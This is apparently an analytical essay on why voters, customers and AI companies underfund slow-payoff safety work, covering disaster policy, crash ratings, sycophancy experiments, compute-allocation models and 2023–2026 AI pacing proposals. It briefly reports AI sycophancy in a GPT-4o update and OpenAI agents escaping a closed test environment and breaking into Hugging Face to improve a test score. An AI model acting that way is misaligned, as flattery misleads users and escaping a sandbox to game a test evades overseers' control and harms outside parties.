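Politicians may neglect prevention because they think voters do not want it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in prevention and relief. On average, people who had learned how much their state spent and how much damage past disasters had caused wanted about six times as much spending on both. Legislators wrongly believed that voters cared more about relief, and reported being less responsive to voters' views on prevention.

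The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* concludes that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by using voters' support for preparedness. Legislators who think that voters dislike prevention are mistaken, but prevention may still win few votes, at least while nobody hears about it. Politicians who expect no reward have little reason to publicise what they have done, which can keep voters unaware of it.

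Criticism after disasters also pushes governments towards relief. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that their agency had shifted its focus partly because critics of its response to a 1989 earthquake and a 1992 hurricane complained mainly about failures to help victims. Politicians do sometimes pay for prevention on a large scale. *To Reduce Disaster Risks, State Lawmakers Focus on Actionable Strategies* (Sanders and Sen, 2025) reports that two federal laws passed in 2021 and 2022 provided more than $50 billion for reducing disaster damage. But most states still spend less than 1 percent of their budgets on managing climate risk, according to a Pew figure cited in *U.S. States Financial Vulnerability to Extreme Weather Disasters*.

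#### Does an approaching election matter?

Ogami's review, *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (2024), found mixed evidence on whether politicians avoid slow investments most when an election is near, as would be expected if short terms of office were the main obstacle. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and a study of 125 countries found fewer new environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to support environmental measures before an election, and local politicians in Canada were no less willing to invest in infrastructure. Counting laws may also exaggerate the effect, since legislators who are busy campaigning probably pass fewer laws of every kind.

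The risk of losing seems to matter more consistently than the date of the election, though there are exceptions. In a study of pension reform in four countries, Alan Jacobs found that governments were more willing to impose costs now for later benefits when they felt safe from defeat. Swedish local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning votes if they felt safe or thought a later government was unlikely to reverse their policies. By contrast, House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental measures at election time.

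Term limits could raise or lower spending on disaster prevention, because a politician who cannot run again has no votes to lose by making an unpopular investment and none to gain from a popular one. Direct evidence on disaster prevention is lacking. The closest evidence is John List and Daniel Sturm's 2006 study of American governors. When governors could not seek re-election, environmental spending tended to fall in states with many environmentalist voters and rise in states with few. The prospect of another election had apparently moved governors towards what local voters wanted, which in some states meant spending more.

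## What customers reward

Unlike voters, who judge everything a government has done in a single choice, customers can compare products and switch at any time. That should give companies a reason to invest in safety, and in some markets it does. Customers are most likely to pay for safety when they can see it, would otherwise bear the harm themselves, and can compare products. Safety work with delayed benefits usually meets none of these conditions.

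The most that a buyer will pay for extra safety is roughly

perceived fall in risk × loss the buyer would bear

Suppose an air bag lowers its owner's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 over the life of the car. At $10 million a life, the figure American policymakers use, the air bag is worth $1,000 to the owner. But someone who has never heard that air bags work will pay nothing for it.

Now suppose an AI company with 100 million customers could fund research that lowers everyone's risk by the same 1 in 10,000 if all its customers paid a little more. The research is also worth $1,000 to each of them, but each supplies only a hundred-millionth of the money, so their own payment buys them safety worth about a thousandth of a cent. Even a patient and well-informed customer would do better to buy the cheaper product and let others pay.

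### Seat belts, air bags and crash ratings

Car buyers bear much of the harm from a crash, yet for decades many of them didn't wear seat belts, an easy way to reduce that harm. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reports that fewer than 20 percent of people in American cars wore belts around 1980, although studies had shown that belts were highly effective. It discusses poor information and costs that fall on others as possible reasons.

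Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered air bags because buyers would pay for them. Buyers became more willing to pay as accounts of real crashes spread through the media and among friends. Regulation also contributed, because from the late 1980s American carmakers had to phase in either air bags or automatic belts.

Used cars give a cleaner measure of what buyers would pay for safety. Federal rules led carmakers to add air bags to particular models from one year to the next, so two otherwise similar used cars could differ in whether they had one. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, used these differences to estimate demand for air bags. Their preferred estimates imply that the median buyer valued preventing a death at $9 million to $11 million, about what policymakers assume.

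Crash ratings let buyers compare cars without waiting for news of accidents. When the European testing programme Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, the Rover 100 received one star. Its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within a year, although the design was old and due for replacement. Within months of the first results, a Volvo earned four stars, a standard that carmakers had complained no car could meet.

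These ratings work because a laboratory can reproduce a crash in a few seconds, but it cannot do this for a cancer that takes fifteen years to develop or for the behaviour of an AI system that does not exist yet.

Strong sales also do not guarantee fewer injuries. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster.

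### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval contributed to the mistake.

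OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no pre-release test for it, and none of the testers explicitly raised it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

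OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over problems with its behaviour, even if users liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI corrected the flattery within days because it was so obvious. Other harms could last much longer under the same system, because a click records only whether an answer pleases someone at the time, and they may not regret following it until a year later.

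### Do people prefer an AI that flatters them?

OpenAI did not publish how strongly users preferred the update, but experiments give some idea. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their past with an AI model. The model sided with half of them and criticised the other half's behaviour.

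People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

Another 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel in which online readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. The flattering answer had larger effects here, raising participants' belief that this person was right by 2 points and reducing their willingness to make amends by 28 percent. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment with similar results, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

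These experiments compared flattery with a model that always disapproved, so they do not show that people prefer flattery to good advice. No one established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

In a follow-up reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI and had 500 people try it alongside a flattering one and a challenging one, without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering AI, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

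In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the flattering AI became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral one (an average rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent no less time with other people.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a growing market for flattery. They asked 1,510 Americans to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some of these decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more flattering. Participants could then choose the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and the researchers carried out that choice for a random 1 percent of them.

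Participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By comparison, they were 5.6 points more likely to ask for a newer model than an older one.

Both sets of results could be right. The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, since 62 percent of its arguments supported what the user was inclined to do, compared with 77 percent for the other version. People may like some flattery but not more than they already get. They may also want sympathy about a quarrel but useful facts about an investment. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot did somewhat better than people who had no AI.

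Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but models have not become more flattering since 2024. Demand therefore seems to keep flattery at a level users find comfortable, which may not be what serves them best. None of these experiments tested whether people would pay more for a safer model.

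### Business buyers and the cost of harm

Businesses that buy AI have a stronger reason than households to pay for some kinds of safety. If an AI system deletes a company's records or leaks its customers' data, the company bears much of the loss, often within days. It can test rival products on its own work, ask for an independent security audit and write penalties into the contract. Better security may also help contain more dangerous models later. But a business has little more reason than a household to fund research that protects everyone.

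A product that hurts its users can also ruin the company that makes it. This may have happened to Character.AI, which runs a service for talking to customised chatbots. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise close it.

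The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but it is hard to tell how much. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators as causes. The company also said AI entertainment was expensive to develop, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits.

The same filing describes a "large and engaged user base". A company looking for a buyer has reason to say so, but if it is true, the pressure came from courts and regulators more than from customers leaving. Families could also name the product they blamed and sue while its maker still existed. People harmed decades later by a mixture of many companies' products would find both much harder.

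### What customers would give up for safer AI

More safety research can also leave customers with a worse service, because both need computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much customers might lose. Unlike Gan's race model, its model has a single AI company and a regulator that decides how the company divides its computing power. Both models start with 50 percent of computing power going to research on stronger models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and with a takeoff period of 18 months that has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

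If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety research, the speed at which safety knowledge builds up, compared with the starting speed, is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5)

Half of the learning comes from studying the models the company has released, which needs no extra computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the safety share to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

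If customers give up this computing power throughout the period, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan assumes the value of the service rises with the square root of this share, so customers lose 11.5 percent of that value. The probability of catastrophe falls to 58 percent.

Making the same total sacrifice early lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, and customers lose less when the company diverts a share of its computing power while it has little of it and its models are weaker. In the best plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and returns to 5 percent halfway through the development of stronger models. If the initial probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

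The table shows how much risk remains when customers give up more.

| Value of services customers give up | Equivalent in months of average service | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75% |
| 11.5% | 2.1 | 51% |
| 34.5% | 6.2 | 36% |
| 69.1% | 12.4 | 30% |

Better models still arrive on the same dates, and the 11.5 percent loss comes to less than 0.4 percent of the value of five years' service. But customers would notice the loss at the start, when their share would fall below 17 percent and the service would be worth at least 39 percent less to them. Many would probably switch to a rival that hadn't made the cut. Gan's model doesn't include rival companies, so in a competitive market the plan would need a rule that applied to all companies.

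The fall from 75 to 51 percent also depends on how well safety research works, which Gan sets by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a version of the model where the danger continues, taking the 11.5 percent steadily from customers still leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

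Customers may not be the best source of the extra computing power either. In Gan's model, if research on stronger models uses more than about 64 percent of all computing power, taking the extra from that research harms customers less than cutting their service further. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power was not for serving paying customers. Some of that served free users and the company's own staff, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

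### Which safety work sells

Customers reward safety that they can check and that protects them, such as crash protection, reliable software and data security. Independent ratings could help them reward some qualities that are harder to see. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 AI models suggests that models could be publicly rated for flattery, although users who enjoy flattery might ignore the ratings.

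Ratings would do much less to support long-term drug monitoring or research on controlling future AI systems, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Some customers would pay out of concern for others, as some players did in the Intergenerational Goods Game, but each could still leave everyone else to pay. Large-scale funding would probably require public money, a tax, or a rule that binds every company.

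## Speed and safety at AI companies and in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, cannot expect customers to pay for safety work that mostly protects other people. They have to fund it with investors' money or with profits they could spend on competing. The record of their choices since 2023 covers only a handful of companies, all of which have rivals.

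### What AI companies put into safety

Estimates of safety work depend heavily on what people count. In 2025, Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical research. He listed organisations and estimated how many safety staff each had, which involves guesswork for large companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort research papers by topic and found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety.

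Spending on AI safety is harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, gave about $46 million in 2023, by McAleese's estimate. Private investors put about $96 billion into AI that year, according to Stanford University's AI Index, or roughly 2,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out the companies' own safety teams, which may well spend more than donors do.

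Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development took between 60 and 75 percent of the company's total computing power, safety work got about 4 percent of the total, slightly less than the 5 percent Gan assumes.

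A single week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. Some safety work also improves products. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company would pay for that work for the short-term profit alone, so the share that goes to work that pays off slowly is probably below 6 percent.

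According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. The present split therefore seems to depend partly on what rivals do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that every company regularly publish such a breakdown and that an independent auditor check it.

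### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade, so the safety work could take years to prove useful, but it had an unusually clear budget.

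OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, based on interviews with about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

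Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it set aside would have been a smaller share of its total each year, because the 20 percent applied only to what it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new one.

The accounts do not show why managers refused the requests. Managers may have discounted a distant benefit, but the same chips could train the next model or serve customers who might otherwise go to Google. The accounts come mostly from people who had left or spoke anonymously, and staff who were satisfied with their budgets had less reason to talk to a reporter.

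### Shorter tests

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By 2025 it was giving some testers only days with its newest models, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as helping users make biological weapons. The company replied that it still put safety first and that it used automated tools and tested nearly finished models.

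Testing can take fewer days without being less thorough. Software can now run tests in hours that once took people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer new tests. But automated tests cover dangers that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4o episode showed that a company can easily miss a problem it has no test for.

The timing suggests that competition played a part. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so much of the testing took place before ChatGPT's launch that November started a race for customers. This is the closest example on record of a frontier company working without close rivals, and OpenAI took its time. But it is a single case, and OpenAI had reason to go slowly in any market because it had never tested such a capable model.

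In July 2026, testers described similar pressure across the industry. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had days to test a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. Good tests had also become expensive. To build a harder test of hacking ability, one testing company would have had to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

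Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". That gives testers a reason to keep quiet about poor access, and the public may hear about only some of the problems. However, people who sell or carry out tests benefit when companies buy more tests.

More time just before release would not solve the whole problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their score on a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can do harm before release, during training or internal tests.

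### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier companies publish a safety framework, a statement of which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Later frameworks made more allowance for competitors' actions.

| Date | Company | What it wrote about rivals |
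|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival's less protected model already posed a serious risk |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its measures would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
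| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped the promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards fell behind |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's change went further. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the "weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, and *Time* reported that the company would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

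These clauses are better evidence of competition than of impatience, because they tie a company's safeguards to what other companies do. An impatient company would want weaker safeguards even if it had no rivals. But a company that simply found its promises burdensome could also use rivals as an excuse, so the stated reasons cannot establish the motive.

Anthropic's argument may also be too strong. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. If so, a lone pause would hurt the company but help everyone else, which makes this a problem of external harm as well as competition.

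### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have also held products back. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

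Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They gave no figure, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI gave up a few days' progress or a real chance of leading.

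Most of these decisions followed a danger that people could already see. Mythos could have helped criminals the week it came out, and Hugging Face knew who had broken into its systems. DuPont's treatment of its workers and its neighbours fits the same pattern. The pauses show that frontier companies will give up some speed to avoid an immediate scandal, but they don't show that the companies would do so for a benefit fifteen years away.

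### Proposals to slow down together

In 2023, the heads of the leading companies mostly rejected a slowdown. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw little point in a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

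By the summer of 2026, many employees of leading AI companies had changed their minds, and more than 1,200 had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international way of slowing development. The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

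#### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed that a group of agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

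Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

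If he was right about the timing, impatience is a poor explanation for continuing at full speed. Even at a discount rate of 20 percent a year, a loss one year away counts for 83 percent of its value. Someone who ignored the danger must have doubted it, expected others to bear most of the damage, or thought slowing down would be worse.

In November, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's view that limits on speed need coordination, but it also means that his essay had done little to slow the company.

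#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

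Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because it does not limit speed. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had set no date for the audits to finish.

#### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

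OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, went beyond audits by proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Progress past each threshold would depend on proof of sufficient safeguards.

A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For each fragment of text, researchers note the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and

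perplexity = e^loss

The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that capping loss has serious drawbacks. Each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index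 of capability. If companies agreed to cap only the loss, they could keep racing by means of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

| Proposal | Limit on speed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Yes, once companies can coordinate | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
| White House accord, September | None | An auditor hired by each company, and its board |
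| Altman and Brockman, November | Thresholds that companies cross only with sufficient safeguards | No outside body named |
| Kaplan, December | Yes, but not based on loss alone | Outside evaluators working inside each company |

The last column matters because the companies Fudenberg and Koh describe can restrain each other only when they can see what the others are doing. Rivals have little reason to trust a limit that each company measures on private code without an outside check. The writer Stephen Downes thought OpenAI's principles amounted to no limits at all, in his commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). OpenAI did give something up by publishing its figures. Pachocki wrote that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

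Larsen and Dean propose limiting the computing power that companies use to develop stronger models, which would avoid the problem of measuring capability. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably not enough.

### Do calls for a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) sets out this charge. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. One Chinese analyst told the newspaper that a safety slowdown could make weaker sales growth look like responsible leadership, and another said that audits cost newcomers more than established firms. David Sacks, a former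 White House AI official, called Amodei's proposal "a regulatory capture".

*Global Times* has its own reasons to doubt Amodei, since it is a Chinese state newspaper and he had supported keeping American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. But others have made similar charges. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

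Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $100 million. Exempting small companies solves much of that problem. A limit on speed, by contrast, restricts the leaders most, although it would also protect their lead if it stopped others from catching up.

Selfish and sincere motives can also lead to the same proposal. A company that fears a catastrophe and a company that fears cheap competitors would both like a rule that slows everyone down. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned because he thought neither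 Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that his concern was sincere rather than a way to protect Anthropic's market share.

Companies' lobbying shows what they want better than their essays do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) identifies Brockman as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic drafted a bill that was stronger in some ways than a proposal already in Congress but would have overridden many state laws. Both companies therefore asked for common rules in public while trying to shape or block particular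 ones.

#### Share offerings and computing contracts

Investors add to the pressure for speed. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by continuing to improve their models. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years.

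Long contracts for computing power make it expensive for an AI company to pause. *Global Times* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month and Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it has a new model to sell. A company with such bills may need revenue soon even if its owners are patient.

Investors in AI companies are paying mainly for future growth. They may punish a company more for falling behind a rival than for a bad quarter, and a three-month safety test can look like falling behind. This problem differs from Stein's, in which managers cut hidden spending to make current earnings look better.

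Financial pressure also makes each company's pace depend on its competitors' pace. If all of them delayed a release by three months, none would lose customers to another frontier developer, but each would still have to pay for its computers. A rule that applied to all of them would therefore remove some, but not all, of this pressure.

### What governments did

#### From Washington's hands-off approach to voluntary tests

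President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and prioritized speed in competing with China.

Mythos changed that within weeks. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of approach. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models widely, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

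The White House then declined to publish the system's rules and shared them only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The secrecy lent some support to the charge about market position, because a company cannot easily prepare for tests it has not been allowed to read about.

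Officials continued to rule out limiting the speed of AI development. Hours before the September accord, Trump promised to "never stifle" the growth of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said earlier that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Congress had not passed any major bill on frontier AI by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted in July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and release frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a later draft from other lawmakers, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period Amodei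 warned about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested principles for a federal law. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

#### State laws

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
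|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The laws in California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which partly addresses the complaint that safety rules overburden small firms. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company above that threshold.

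The three laws mainly give outsiders more information about AI companies, and none of them limits the speed of development. Once a company has published a framework, customers, investors and courts can see whether it later weakens its promises, and an incident report can reveal a danger before it becomes a disaster. A state that acted on its own to limit the pace of development would risk driving companies elsewhere.

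#### China

Until recently, Chinese companies published little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently all Chinese, in which developers published a safety report for only about 31 (3.6 percent). That began to change in late 2026, when Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside tests of its new model, Moonshot reduced its latest model's hacking ability, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

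The Chinese government also released a policy document in September that added loss of control over AI to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke argues that this weakens the American claim that slowing down is pointless because China would not follow. She may be right that it weakens the claim somewhat, but safety reports and filters do not slow development much, and China has not offered to limit its pace.

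Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. After they met again in November, Trump said both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Such talks may build trust, which matters a great deal in a stag hunt, but neither side has yet made a concession that would slow its AI development.

### What the public wanted

Polls give little evidence that voters wanted faster AI development. In July 2023, 72 percent of American voters told the AI Policy Institute they would rather slow AI development, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it had an interest in the result. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

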